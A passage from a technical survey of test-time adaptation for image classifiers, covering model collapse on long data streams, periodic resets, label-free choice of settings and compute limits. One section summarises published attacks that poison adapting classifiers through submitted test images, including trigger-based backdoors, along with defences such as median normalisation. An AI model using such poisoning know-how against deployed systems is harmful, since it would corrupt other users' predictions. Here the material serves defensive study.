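| Tent | 53.3 | 77.6 | 93.0 | 97.5 | 98.3 | 92.8 |
| NOTE | 45.7 | 53.0 | 58.2 | 63.5 | 98.2 | 73.8 |
| LAME | 22.4 | 30.4 | 43.9 | 21.8 | 32.3 | 40.5 |
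| RoTTA | 31.8 | 36.7 | 40.9 | 25.4 | 42.9 | 35.0 |

These figures help separate failures caused by the stream from failures caused by accumulated updates. Batch statistics carry nothing over between batches. Their error was high from the first corruption and then stayed between 45% and 59%, so it reflects the composition of the batches. Tent started only five points worse, but its error reached 93% by the third corruption, and that further rise must come from updates carried forward. NOTE protects the network against correlated batches but still collapsed later in the stream.

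Removing parts of RoTTA led to the same conclusion. On CIFAR-10-C, replacing the slowly changing statistics with batch statistics raised the error from 25.2% to 75.4%, almost the same as the 75.2% from batch statistics alone. On CIFAR-100-C, the same change raised the error less, from 35.0% to 51.3%, but replacing the teacher and age weighting with plain entropy minimisation raised it much further, to 95.0%.

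RoTTA had the best average, but LAME had a lower error on eight of the 15 CIFAR-100-C corruptions. RoTTA's lead came from corruptions on which the source model does badly, such as Gaussian noise and pixelation, where LAME has few correct predictions to spread. On three corruptions, RoTTA did slightly worse than the frozen source model. The stream also passes through each corruption only once, and Sójka and colleagues include RoTTA among the teacher-based methods that lose accuracy on longer sequences.

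### A benchmark for long runs

A benchmark that tests the effect of duration alone has to be long, without correlated classes or sudden jumps in difficulty. The usual ImageNet-C sequence of 15 corruptions has only 750,000 images. The corruptions also differ greatly in difficulty, so a drop in accuracy may mean either that the model is collapsing or that the next corruption is harder.

Press and colleagues built *Continuously Changing Corruptions* (CCC) to avoid these problems. Every image gets two of the 15 corruptions, applied one after the other. As the stream proceeds, the first becomes less severe and the second more severe, in steps of a quarter of a severity level. When the first has disappeared, a new corruption begins to replace the second.

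To control difficulty, the benchmark uses the accuracy of a frozen ResNet-50, measured on 5,000 images for each combination of corruptions and severities, or 463 million images in all. For each transition, the software picks a path along which this accuracy stays close to 34%, 17% or 2%, the targets for CCC-Easy, CCC-Medium and CCC-Hard. The speed of change depends on whether each step along the path lasts 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images. Three difficulties, three speeds and three random orders of the corruptions give 27 runs.

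Each run has 7.5 million images, or about 117,000 updates with batches of 64. The images come from the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set, so each photograph appears about 150 times on average, with new crops, flips and corruptions. The order is random, so each batch contains a reasonable mix of classes.

They tested a ResNet-50 on the three CCC splits and on two shorter sequences. One is the usual sequence of ImageNet-C corruptions, and the other uses 12 corruptions that account for the distances between objects. The table gives accuracy in percent.

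| Method | ImageNet-C sequence | 3D corruptions | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard | Mean of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 18.0 | 31.5 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 | 20.5 |
| Batch statistics only | 31.5 | 35.7 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 | 28.9 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 24.4 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 9.2 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 37.6 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 | 19.1 |
| EATA without its penalty | 43.8 | 42.7 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
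| EATA | 41.8 | 43.6 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 | 35.5 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 45.2 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 | 37.9 |

Recomputing batch statistics, which needs no gradients, did at least as well as the frozen model on all five test sets. Each batch contained a fair mix of classes, so this doesn't contradict the results on correlated streams. It shows that a long stream doesn't harm a method that keeps nothing from earlier batches. CoTTA, by contrast, did better than batch statistics on the two shorter sequences but worse than the frozen model on all three CCC splits. EATA without its penalty looked like one of the best methods on the short sequences, but its accuracy fell to about 1% on CCC-Medium.

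Sójka and colleagues obtained a similar result with CoTTA's consistency loss alone. A student with a moving-average teacher averaged 1.6% accuracy on CCC, compared with 16.8% for the frozen model and 27.2% for a student with a fixed teacher.

Repeated updates can do harm even when the distribution never changes. Press and colleagues reproduced this in a two-dimensional model with two balanced classes and one fixed shift, adapting the model on all the data at once. With moderate noise nearly perpendicular to the direction separating the classes, Tent found a good solution and stayed there. With stronger noise, it reached the good solution but then moved on to an inaccurate one with lower entropy.

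A long stream doesn't always cause collapse. Press and colleagues ran Tent on shuffled CIFAR-10-C for 100 million images without a collapse. On Yuan and colleagues' correlated CIFAR-10-C stream of only 150,000 images, Tent's error rose from 74.3% to 89.2%, close to chance. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that correlated batches can make errors accumulate faster.

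CCC keeps the difficulty of its corruptions constant, so it can't show whether an adapted model still works when conditions improve. It also contains no foreign inputs.

### Resetting the model every 1,000 steps

Press and colleagues proposed RDumb as a simple baseline alongside the benchmark. It uses EATA's loss and image filters without the penalty on weight changes, and restores the source weights after every 1,000 updates. RDumb scored 38.9% on CCC-Medium, where the same version of EATA without the reset fell to about 1%.

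Resetting works here because the model adapts quickly. On four corruptions held out of the main tests, accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 updates, and then declined more slowly than it had risen. Resetting every 1,000 updates therefore gives the model time to recover after each reset and stops the decline before it goes far. EATA's penalty also limits the decline, but it slows adaptation from the start, which probably explains why EATA does worse than the version without the penalty on the ordinary ImageNet-C sequence.

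Accuracy drops after each fixed reset. On a network with batch normalisation, the drop is limited because the system still uses current batch statistics. On CCC-Easy, batch statistics alone give 42.6% accuracy, compared with RDumb's overall average of 49.3%. A network that doesn't use batch statistics falls all the way back to the frozen model's accuracy. Recovery time also depends on how fast data arrive. If a camera fills one batch per minute, 200 updates take more than three hours.

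The operator also has to choose the interval. Press and colleagues did so on the four held-out corruptions, where the choice made little difference over a wide range:

| Updates between resets | 125 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 42.1 | 44.4 | 46.0 | 46.7 | 46.5 | 46.4 |

This interval then worked on all five test sets. EATA's penalty strength transferred less well. The best value on the held-out corruptions was 100, but on CCC-Hard it gave 3.8% accuracy, compared with 8.7% for the original value of 2,000. RDumb beat EATA in the main comparison even though EATA used the original value, which was the better one on CCC.

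But all of these streams had shuffled classes, and their conditions changed at broadly similar speeds. On CCC-Medium, moving from one corruption to the next at the middle speed takes about 1,060 updates, close to RDumb's reset interval of 1,000. On the correlated stream of Yuan and colleagues, Tent's error reached 93% on the third corruption, before the 500th update. Tent lacks RDumb's filters and the network was different, but a collapse that fast would happen long before the first reset.

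A reset also discards what the model has learned about conditions that will return. With fixed resets, a car's classifier has to adapt to darkness again every night. The transformer that Doloriel and colleagues adapted with block masks kept improving over ten passes through ImageNet-C, which it could not have done if it had been reset every 1,000 updates.

### Adaptive resets and recurring conditions

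A system can instead reset when it detects a problem, as SAR does when its average entropy becomes very low. It is hard to find a signal that appears early enough and only when something is wrong. Boudiaf and colleagues ran Tent with three learning rates on a stream grouped by class. Entropy fell in all three runs, while accuracy collapsed in two, and the entropy curves alone didn't show which. Press and colleagues found that a network's normalisation weights grow continually under entropy minimisation, but the growth became obvious only after accuracy had collapsed.

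Other methods pull the model back gradually. ROID continually averages the current weights with the source weights, which avoids sudden drops but restrains useful changes along with harmful ones. PeTTA, which Hoang and colleagues proposed in 2024 for conditions that keep returning, measures how far the model's features have drifted from the source model's and pulls the weights back more strongly as the drift grows. Sójka and colleagues point out that PeTTA needs source data and tuning.

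ReservoirTTA handles recurring conditions by keeping several adapted models. It groups incoming images by visual style and sends each one to the model adapted to similar images. When night returns, for example, the system can use the model it adapted on previous nights, and daylight updates no longer interfere with it. But each model still learns from unlabelled images, so its errors can accumulate over many nights.

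## Attacks through the test inputs

The foreign photographs and noise in the SoTTA experiments entered the stream by chance, but an attacker can choose inputs for the damage they do. Altering an image can make a frozen classifier misclassify it, but this does not affect the predictions anyone else receives. An adapting classifier learns from its test inputs, so whoever supplies them also supplies training data. An attacker can therefore poison it by submitting unlabelled images for classification, without the access to the training set needed to poison an ordinary classifier.

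*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) identifies two ways a malicious input can affect predictions for other people's inputs. First, a malicious image changes the batch-normalisation statistics, which changes the predictions for other images in the batch. If the system computes fresh statistics for each batch, this effect ends with that batch. Second, a malicious image contributes to the gradient used to update the weights, and the altered weights remain in use for later batches, including those with no malicious images.

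Tent on a network with batch normalisation can be attacked by both routes. A system that recomputes batch statistics without learning can be attacked only by the first, and a network with layer normalisation only by the second.

### How one outlier shifts a batch

Suppose a batch has five images, and one channel takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the layer turns the 5 into 1.41. An attacker then replaces the middle image with one that produces a value of 33, which raises the mean to 9 and the standard deviation to 12.1. The layer now turns the 5 into −0.33, so the signal from the fifth image changes sign even though the attacker did not alter that image.

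If m of the n values in a batch lie a distance L above the mean of the others, they raise the batch mean by mL/n. A single value can therefore move the mean any distance if L can be made large enough. The limited range of pixel values restricts L in practice, but a deep network has many normalisation layers, and each passes its distortion on to the next. Wu and colleagues suspect that networks with more of these layers are easier to attack. Their attack was less successful on a VGG-19 with 16 such layers than on a ResNet-26 with 28.

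### What the attacker knows and controls

The danger depends heavily on the *threat model*, the set of assumptions about the attacker. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the model's current weights. In a *grey-box* attack, the attacker knows only part of this, typically the original weights, which may come from a public download. Four studies make the following assumptions:

- Wu and colleagues give the attacker the current weights and let them read the other images in the batch, as a malicious insider might.
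- Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *MedBN*, also give the attacker the adaptation method, the defence and the other images' labels. They treat this as a worst case.
- Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, allow only the original weights and the predictions that the attacker receives for their own images.
- Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, allow the original weights but no knowledge of the adaptation method or of other users' images.

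| Study | Attacker's share of the inputs | When the malicious inputs arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 2.5–20% in the main tests | In the victim's batch |
| Park and colleagues | 10–20% in the main tests | In one batch or in every batch |
| Su and colleagues | Half | Spread through the stream or in bursts |
| Nguyen and Nguyen | Half, with further tests down to 10% | In the victim's batch |

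Su and colleagues argue that earlier work exaggerated the risk, because a cloud service normally hides its current weights and its users' images. They also object to an attack by Cong and colleagues that submits all the malicious inputs before the model starts adapting to ordinary ones. But their own attacker has the advantage of submitting as many images as all other users combined, according to Nguyen and Nguyen, who use the same ratio.

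### Changing predictions within a batch

In a *targeted* attack, the attacker tries to make the model assign a particular unaltered image to a chosen wrong class. Wu and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-C at severity 3, using a ResNet-50 and batches of 200. With ten malicious images in the batch (5%), the attack succeeded in 92.8% to 99.5% of trials, depending on which of six adaptation methods the system used. Five images were enough in 58% to 81% of trials. CIFAR-10-C was harder to attack. Ten malicious images succeeded in about a quarter of trials, and 40 succeeded in 83% to 93%.

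On ImageNet-C, recomputing the batch statistics without any learning was the most vulnerable of the six methods. Most of these attacks worked only through the statistics, so they provide little evidence about lasting harm to the weights.

An *indiscriminate* attack tries to make the model less accurate on all the other images. On ImageNet-C, 20 malicious images raised Tent's error on the other 180 from 45.5% to 75.0%. A targeted attack can be much harder to notice. On CIFAR-10-C, one version succeeded more than 75% of the time while lowering accuracy on the remaining images by only about two points. Even when Wu and colleagues limited the attacker to almost invisible changes, 32 malicious images per batch gave nearly 100% success on ImageNet-C.

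They tested two kinds of defence:

- *A robust source model.* They started from networks that had undergone *adversarial training*, which uses images altered to fool the model. This reduced the success of eight malicious images by about 80%, but 32 images still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Accuracy on corrupted images held up in these tests. Park and colleagues warn, however, that adversarial training lowers accuracy on test data, and an operator who has only a finished classifier can't apply it.
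- *Stored statistics.* No test input can change the statistics from training, so they mixed these with the batch statistics. On ImageNet-C, accuracy fell only when the stored statistics had more than 60% of the weight. They also used stored statistics alone in the last few layers, where the attack caused the largest distortions, at a cost of up to about two points of accuracy. Together, these changes roughly halved the success of 20 malicious images against an ordinary source model.

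Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can overcome both defences by submitting more images.

### Medians instead of means

Park and colleagues replace the batch mean with the median, which an outlier can't move far. In the five-image example, the attacker's value of 33 raises the median only from 3 to 4. They prove that the median stays within the range of the honest values as long as the attacker controls fewer than half of the values.

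However, MedBN still measures the spread with an average, the mean squared distance from the median. In the example, the outlier raises the resulting standard deviation to 13.1. The legitimate value of 5 becomes 0.08, which is still positive but much smaller than it would be without the outlier. Park and colleagues also tried using a median for the spread, which gave a strong defence but substantially reduced accuracy.

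The next table compares the two versions at severity 5, with no weight updates. All figures are percentages.

| | ImageNet-C, mean | ImageNet-C, median | CIFAR-10-C, mean | CIFAR-10-C, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's share of the batch | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Success of targeted attacks | 97.8 | 0.4 | 83.9 | 19.2 |
| Error under indiscriminate attack | 81.5 | 69.7 | 31.0 | 22.3 |
| Error without an attack | 66.6 | 69.6 | 14.9 | 15.2 |

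On ImageNet-C, the median stops almost all targeted attacks but adds three points of error when there is no attack. On CIFAR-10-C, it adds much less error but also protects less. When the attacker's share rose to 40% on that dataset, targeted attacks on MedBN succeeded 38.3% of the time.

A running average of the statistics, similar to RoTTA's, also helped, reducing the success rate of targeted attacks on ImageNet-C to 11.0% without medians. But it makes the system adapt more slowly to real changes in conditions.

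### Poisoning the weight updates

Su and colleagues studied how attacks harm other users over a whole stream. They ran several attacks on the standard continual benchmarks at severity 5, spreading the malicious images evenly through the stream. The table gives error rates in percent on the benign images, without an attack and under the attack that did the most damage to each method.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
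|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 43.8 | 46.2 | 82.1 |
| Tent | 19.7 → 73.9 | 60.3 → 92.1 | 63.5 → 78.0 |
| EATA | 18.0 → 45.2 | 32.2 → 47.3 | – |
| SAR | 18.9 → 26.8 | 31.6 → 56.1 | 61.3 → 72.6 |
| CoTTA | 16.5 → 18.3 | 32.1 → 32.8 | 63.0 → 68.8 |
| ROID | 16.4 → 19.1 | 29.1 → 32.3 | 53.4 → 59.9 |

They conclude that adaptation is more robust than earlier studies suggested. This is fair for CoTTA and ROID, but Tent did far worse under attack than the frozen model on CIFAR-10-C. On ImageNet-C, every method they tested had a lower error under attack than the frozen model. Concentrating the malicious images in bursts usually changed the results little, although it raised CoTTA's worst error on ImageNet-C to 72.4%.

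Researchers tested which parts protect a model by adding them to plain entropy minimisation on CIFAR-10-C. They used two attacks, one with images that leave the model uncertain and the other with images that it confidently misclassifies.

| Added to entropy minimisation | Error, uncertain images (%) | Error, confident images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.9 | 54.1 |
| Entropy threshold | 35.9 | 46.2 |
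| Threshold and altered copies | 20.1 | 24.0 |
| Threshold, altered copies and moving average | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Random restoration alone | 50.7 | 29.7 |
| All four | 20.3 | 20.4 |

The entropy threshold removes many uncertain images but few confident mistakes. Park and colleagues found the same weakness in the filters of EATA and SoTTA. When 20% of a batch was malicious, at least 15% of the images that passed the filters were malicious. These images also produced small gradients, so SAR's flat-minimum loss, which is designed to protect against large gradients, does little to stop them.

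CoTTA's error rates without an attack show that altered copies and a moving average need not reduce accuracy on clean streams, but they add computation. On long streams, CoTTA can become less accurate than the frozen model even without an attack. A moving average only delays the effect of malicious updates, so one pass through a benchmark reveals little about an attack that lasts for months.

### Misclassifying only images with a trigger

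An attack may be noticed if it ruins accuracy for everyone or makes the model give a whole class the same wrong label. Nguyen and Nguyen make this criticism of earlier work, including a grey-box attack that Rifat and colleagues published in 2025. That attack also needs no access to other users' images, but it affects whole classes, so the model predicts the attacker's label noticeably often.

Their own attacker wants the model to misclassify only images that carry a *trigger*, such as a small patch on an object, and to classify all others normally. The attacker can't alter the victim's image after submission, so the trigger has to get into it some other way. Resembling the victim's class isn't enough for an image to be misclassified, and images from several classes can carry the same trigger.

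One study tested five adaptation methods that use batch statistics, including Tent, EATA and SAR, on batches of 200 images. The attacker supplied half of each batch, and 5% of the images carried a trigger. Depending on the method and trigger, the model assigned the attacker's chosen label to 79% to 96% of the triggered images on CIFAR-10-C, 67% to 93% on CIFAR-100-C and 88% to 97% on ImageNet-C. Without an attack, it assigned that label to less than 4% of them.

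When they adapted Rifat and colleagues' attack to this task, it succeeded 50% to 63% of the time on CIFAR-10-C and changed the overall predictions more than the newer attack did. The comparison favours the newer attack, which they designed for triggers from the start.

The success rate depends strongly on the attacker's share of each batch. It averaged about 60% when the share varied evenly between 10% and 50%, and about 38% when the share was mostly near 10%. The attack also worked better under heavier corruption, where adaptation is most useful.

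Existing defences gave mixed protection on CIFAR-10-C:

- MedBN still allowed 72% to 84% success. The attacker supplied half of each batch, which is the point at which the median's guarantee ends, so this does not contradict the much better results of Park and colleagues at 10% and 20%.
- Entropy filters failed because the malicious images had even lower entropy than the honest ones.
- CoTTA reduced success to about 13%, but a modified attack raised it to about 41%.
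- A method that tries to remove visible patches before classification left success at 51% to 66%.

Nguyen and Nguyen judged how well their attack was hidden by how much it changed the entropy of the model's predictions and their consistency across altered copies of each input. The changes were smaller than those caused by the adapted attack of Rifat and colleagues, but still measurable. Confident errors could also make alarms based on the model's uncertainty unreliable, such as the one that Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) propose in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*.

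### Keeping users' inputs apart

Neither route works if the system adapts to each input alone and then restores the source weights. MEMO and the masked-autoencoder method do this, as long as they don't use batch statistics. An attacker can still alter the image they want misclassified, as with a frozen classifier, but can't affect predictions for anyone else's inputs. Wu and colleagues leave these methods out of their attack for this reason, and add that single-input methods usually perform worse than methods that use whole batches. MEMO, for example, was less accurate and far slower than Tent on ImageNet-C.

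An operator could instead keep a separate adapted copy of the model for each user and batch each user's images separately. Each copy could then learn from several images, and a malicious account would damage only its own copy. But each copy would have less data to learn from, and the operator would have to store more weights. Separate copies would not help when one user's stream contains other people's material, as in a moderation system that checks uploads from the public. None of the four studies tests this arrangement.

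Periodic resets of a shared model limit how long poisoned weights remain in use. They don't protect the current batch, and an attacker can start again after each reset.

### How realistic the assumptions are

The attack that succeeded with only 5% of a batch requires an attacker who can read both the current weights and the other users' images. Wu and colleagues say that this information might be difficult to obtain. An attacker is more likely to know the original weights, since many operators start from public models. In a test of Tent on CIFAR-10-C, Park and colleagues found that an attacker with only the original weights succeeded 53.7% of the time, compared with 72.4% for one with the current weights. Both attackers controlled 20% of the batch and could read the rest.

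The grey-box attacks that need no access to other images instead require the attacker to supply a large share of the inputs. Supplying half would be hard on a busy public service, but easier on a small one, at a quiet hour or with many accounts. To exploit shared statistics, the attacker's inputs must also be in the same batch as the victim's, which is impossible if the service handles each request separately.

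An attacker can't upload files to a car that adapts only to its own camera, and would have to put objects or patterns in front of the lens often enough to influence a batch. A patch on a road sign could serve as a trigger, but the attacker would still need a way to supply the malicious inputs that train the model to react to it.

All four studies tested their attacks on research benchmarks, and Nguyen and Nguyen state that they did not target any deployed system. The studies show that these attacks can work under the stated conditions, but they don't document an attack on a deployed adapting classifier or show how often one might occur.

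## When a frozen model does as well or better

A frozen model has no learning rate to choose, takes no extra computation, and gives an attacker no updates to poison. Adaptation has to improve accuracy enough to outweigh these advantages. Most of the gains reported so far came from adapting weak source models, such as a ResNet-50 that classifies only 18% of ImageNet-C correctly at severity 5. An operator who expects bad weather or poor cameras would probably start from a better network.

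### Stronger source models

Press and colleagues tested EATA and RDumb with nine networks on CCC-Medium, the medium-difficulty version of their benchmark of slowly changing data. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the networks. The second ResNet-50 was trained on heavily distorted images.

| Network | Frozen | EATA | RDumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.3 | 35.4 | 38.9 |
| ResNet-50, strong augmentation | 38.9 | 52.3 | 51.9 |
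| Swin transformer | 33.2 | 35.6 | 36.5 |
| MaxViT transformer | 45.1 | 47.1 | 49.9 |
| ViT-B/16 transformer | 42.0 | 38.5 | 50.2 |

EATA did worse than the frozen model on only one of the nine networks, the ViT-B/16. The usual, shorter ImageNet-C sequence would not have shown this, because there EATA beat the same frozen transformer by 44.4% to 40.1%. RDumb, which resets the weights every 1,000 updates, beat the frozen model on all nine.

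Adaptation improved the Swin and MaxViT transformers much less than the ResNets. High accuracy before adaptation can't fully explain the difference, because the frozen Swin was less accurate than the augmented ResNet-50 but gained only 3.3 points from RDumb, while the ResNet gained 13.0. Part of the difference probably comes from batch normalisation. Recomputing the batch statistics on the new data, with no other adaptation, gives about half of the ordinary ResNet-50's gain, and a network with layer normalisation can't improve this way.

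With strong augmentation, the frozen ResNet-50 reached 38.9% accuracy, the same as RDumb with the ordinary ResNet-50. Combining strong augmentation with RDumb gave 51.9%, so the two must correct partly different errors. Rusak, Schneider and colleagues also report in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) that adaptation can still improve robust models pre-trained on more data. They advise researchers to test adaptation on the most robust model available, since practitioners would start from that one.

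### From corrupted photographs to driving scenes

Sójka, Cygert and colleagues (2023), in *AR-TTA*, compared the same methods on artificial corruptions and on two driving benchmarks. For CLAD-C, which consists of real photographs with natural changes in weather, light and traffic, they trained a ResNet-50 on the first of six sequences and tested it on the other five. SHIFT-C consists of simulated scenes, with clear daytime weather for training and other weather and times of day for testing. The table gives accuracy in percent.

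| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CLAD-C, day | CLAD-C, night | CLAD-C, all | SHIFT-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 56.5 | 86.2 | 73.1 | 81.7 | 93.4 |
| Batch statistics only | 75.0 | 71.1 | 69.6 | 70.6 | 86.0 |
| Tent | 76.7 | 71.4 | 70.3 | 71.1 | 82.7 |
| EATA | 78.2 | 71.2 | 69.6 | 70.6 | 86.1 |
| CoTTA | 75.7 | 71.1 | 73.2 | 71.8 | 78.6 |
| AR-TTA | 79.1 | 86.4 | 75.3 | 82.6 | 93.7 |

Methods that raised accuracy by about 20 points on CIFAR-10-C lowered it by about ten on CLAD-C. The loss was largest by day, when the frozen model was already accurate. At night, CoTTA matched the frozen model. On SHIFT-C, CoTTA's average per-class accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 91.3% for the frozen model, so accuracy must have fallen most on the rarer classes.

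Sójka and colleagues attribute these losses to correlation between consecutive driving images, which distorts the batch statistics, and to a shift mild enough that the stored statistics still work well. Running the same images in shuffled order would have separated the two explanations, but they did not do this.

Their own method, AR-TTA, mixes the two sets of statistics:

φ = (1 − β) φ_S + β φ_T, where β = 1 − exp(−γD)

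Here φ_S holds the stored statistics and φ_T those of the current batch. D measures how far the batch's statistics are from the ones in use, and γ sets how strongly the system reacts. The batch gets about 10% of the weight when γD is 0.1 and about 86% when γD is 2. The system also smooths β over time. AR-TTA also trains a student model, with a moving-average teacher, on blends of test images and stored source images. It blends the test images' pseudo-labels with the source images' true labels in the same proportions.

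On CLAD-C, pseudo-labels alone gave 70.6%, and adding the teacher did not change this. The mixed statistics raised it to 82.2%. Replaying source images gave no further gain, and blending those images with test images brought it to 82.6%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from undoing the damage done by batch statistics. The full AR-TTA method beats the frozen model by only 0.9 points on CLAD-C and 0.3 on SHIFT-C, and it requires the operator to keep labelled source data.

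In the CoTTA experiments on real driving photographs, Tent also did worse than the frozen model even though the network was a transformer, so batch statistics don't explain every drop in performance on driving data.

### Source models and shifts that adaptation can't handle

*On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023), by Zhao, Liu and colleagues, presents TTAB, a benchmark for testing how general such failures are. TTAB covers ten adaptation algorithms, many kinds of shift and two evaluation protocols. The benefit of adaptation varied greatly with the quality and properties of the source model, so a gain measured on one network is poor evidence that another will improve, even on the same test images.

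Zhao and colleagues also found that no method handled every common kind of shift, even with the best settings. The methods failed on changes in class frequency and on *correlation shifts*, in which a cue that went with a class in training no longer does. For example, a classifier trained on pictures of waterbirds on lakes and land birds in forests may rely on the background. It will then label a duck in a forest as a land bird, perhaps with high confidence. Minimising entropy makes the model more confident in that mistake, and recomputing the normalisation statistics provides no information about which cue to use.

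### Choosing settings without labels

Every method that learns needs a learning rate, and most need other settings too. Researchers often choose these settings using test-set labels, which an operator doesn't have, or don't say how they chose them. Testing settings on the first few thousand images is also unreliable, because each prediction depends on all the updates before it, and a setting that works at first can cause collapse later.

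*Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* compares ways of choosing settings for several methods on five datasets. The researchers ran each method with eight combinations of learning rate and momentum, plus eight more for SAR and EATA, and then applied each of these rules to pick a run:

- *Source accuracy.* Pick the run whose adapted model is most accurate on labelled images from the original conditions.
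- *Another dataset.* Use the settings that worked best on a different benchmark for which labels exist.
- *Entropy.* Pick the run with the most confident predictions.
- *Consistency.* Pick the run whose predictions change least when the software alters the images.
- *Neighbourhood density.* Pick the run in which images with similar predictions form the densest groups in feature space.

They compared these with two ways of choosing that use test labels, one with labels for 100 randomly selected images and the other with all the labels. The table shows percent accuracy on ImageNet-C, where the frozen model scored 18.0%.

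| Rule | Tent | EATA | AdaContrast | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | 28.0 | 28.9 | 33.3 | 24.2 |
| Another dataset | 31.1 | 14.6 | 31.8 | 23.9 |
| Entropy | 1.5 | 2.0 | 33.3 | 22.6 |
| Consistency | 29.8 | 23.4 | 3.9 | 24.4 |
| Neighbourhood density | 28.0 | 19.3 | 31.8 | 23.4 |
| 100 test labels | 30.3 | 32.3 | 31.8 | 23.6 |
| All test labels | 31.4 | 36.0 | 33.3 | 25.0 |

A selection rule tends to fail when it scores the quantity that the method optimises. Tent and EATA minimise entropy, so the run with the lowest entropy is often one that has collapsed onto a single class. AdaContrast trains the network to treat altered copies of an input alike, and choosing its run by consistency led to a collapsed one. The researchers therefore suggest choosing by consistency for methods that minimise entropy, and by neighbourhood density for methods that optimise consistency. Runs chosen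 this way usually scored within a few points of those chosen with all the labels.

But the advice did not hold on longer streams. When the test data repeated ten times, choosing AdaContrast's setting by density gave 7.4% accuracy on ImageNet-R, compared with 36.2% for the frozen model. Choosing settings on another dataset also became unreliable. For Tent on CIFAR-100-C, it gave 28.7%, compared with 60.4% for the best available setting and 53.6% for the frozen model on one pass.

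Of the rules for choosing settings without test labels, only source accuracy clearly separated usable runs from collapsed ones. It often missed the best setting, falling 7.1 points short for EATA on ImageNet-C, and it requires labelled source data. MEMO was the least sensitive to the choice of rule because it keeps no changes from one input to the next, but it was the slowest method.

The way researchers choose settings affects published rankings. When the researchers used all the labels to choose settings, EATA ranked second and Tent ranked sixth. Under four of the five label-free rules, Tent ranked above EATA.

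Choosing a setting using 100 labelled images usually gave accuracy within one point of the best setting. A sample of that size measures accuracy with a standard error of about five points, but all the runs use the same 100 images, and bad settings often fail by far more than five points. The sample is therefore good at ruling out collapse but less good at finding the best of several working settings. For EATA on ImageNet-C, the chosen setting was 3.7 points less accurate than the best one.

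Even when settings were chosen using all the test labels, some methods did worse than the frozen model or barely better. On DomainNet-126, the frozen model scored 54.7%. AdaContrast reached 56.5%, but the other six methods scored between 52.2% and 54.4%. On ImageNet-V2's re-collected photographs, Tent, EATA and SAR gained at most 0.2 points over the frozen model's 58.7%, though MEMO gained 4.5. The experiments used batches of ten, which puts methods that rely on batch statistics at a disadvantage.

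### When the stream does not wait

Most benchmarks hold back the next batch until the system has finished adapting to the current one, but a camera keeps producing images. In *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints*, Alfarra, Itani and colleagues (2023) tested methods on a stream where batches arrive as fast as the frozen model can classify them. A method that takes three times as long as the frozen model adapts to only one batch in three, and the most recently adapted model classifies the others without learning from them.

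Tent adapted to one in three batches on average, and MEMO to about one in 54. DDA, which uses a diffusion model to clean each image before classification, adapted to one in 810. The table gives error rates in percent for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at severity 5, with the model reset before each corruption.

| Method | Stream waits | Stream does not wait |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 82.0 | 82.0 |
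| Batch statistics mixed with stored ones | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| EATA | 52.0 | 55.6 |
| SHOT | 59.9 | 59.1 |
| Tent | 57.3 | 61.6 |
| SAR | 56.2 | 63.4 |
| CoTTA | 61.5 | 68.0 |
| MEMO | 76.3 | 81.9 |
| DDA | 64.4 | 82.0 |

MEMO and DDA lost nearly all of their gain, and CoTTA had a higher error than mixed batch statistics, which take almost no extra time. EATA remained the best method because it uses only the forward pass to select which images to skip. SAR is slower because it needs a gradient for this selection.

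These rankings depend on how fast the data arrive. SAR had a lower error than Tent when the stream ran at an eighth of its original speed or less, but Tent did better at a quarter or more. When Alfarra and colleagues ran the corruptions one after another without resets, methods that don't filter their images did better when they skipped batches and so made fewer updates, probably because they had less chance to overfit the early corruptions.

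Time pressure alone rarely made adaptation worse than the frozen model. On a vision transformer, SAR's error rose from 43.8% to 54.5%, still far below the frozen model's 70.1%. RoTTA was an exception, as its error on a correlated CIFAR-10-C stream rose from 26.5% to 49.0%, above the frozen model's 43.5%. RoTTA learns from a memory of recent images, and a slow system fills that memory with less varied images.

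The protocol also assumes the hardware can run the current model on new images while it computes an update. On a small device, the two tasks would compete for the same processor, so real delays could be longer.

### Adapting without gradients

Small devices present other obstacles. Computing gradients requires keeping every layer's intermediate results in memory. Many deployed networks store their weights as 8-bit integers, and the rounding prevents useful gradients from passing through the layers. Some chips have built-in weights that can't be changed.

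Niu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes*, avoid all three problems with a method called FOA. It leaves the transformer's weights alone and learns a *prompt*, a few extra vectors placed in front of the image patches. The system works as follows:

1. Before deployment, it runs a small set of unlabelled source images through the network and records the mean and standard deviation of the class token at each layer. For ImageNet, 32 images are enough.
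2. For each test batch, it draws K candidate prompts from a normal distribution.
3. It runs the batch through the network once with each candidate and computes a score.
4. It outputs the predictions of the best-scoring candidate and moves the normal distribution towards the better candidates.

The score, which should be low, is

Σ H(x) + λ Σᵢ ( ‖μᵢ − μᵢˢ‖ + ‖σᵢ − σᵢˢ‖ )

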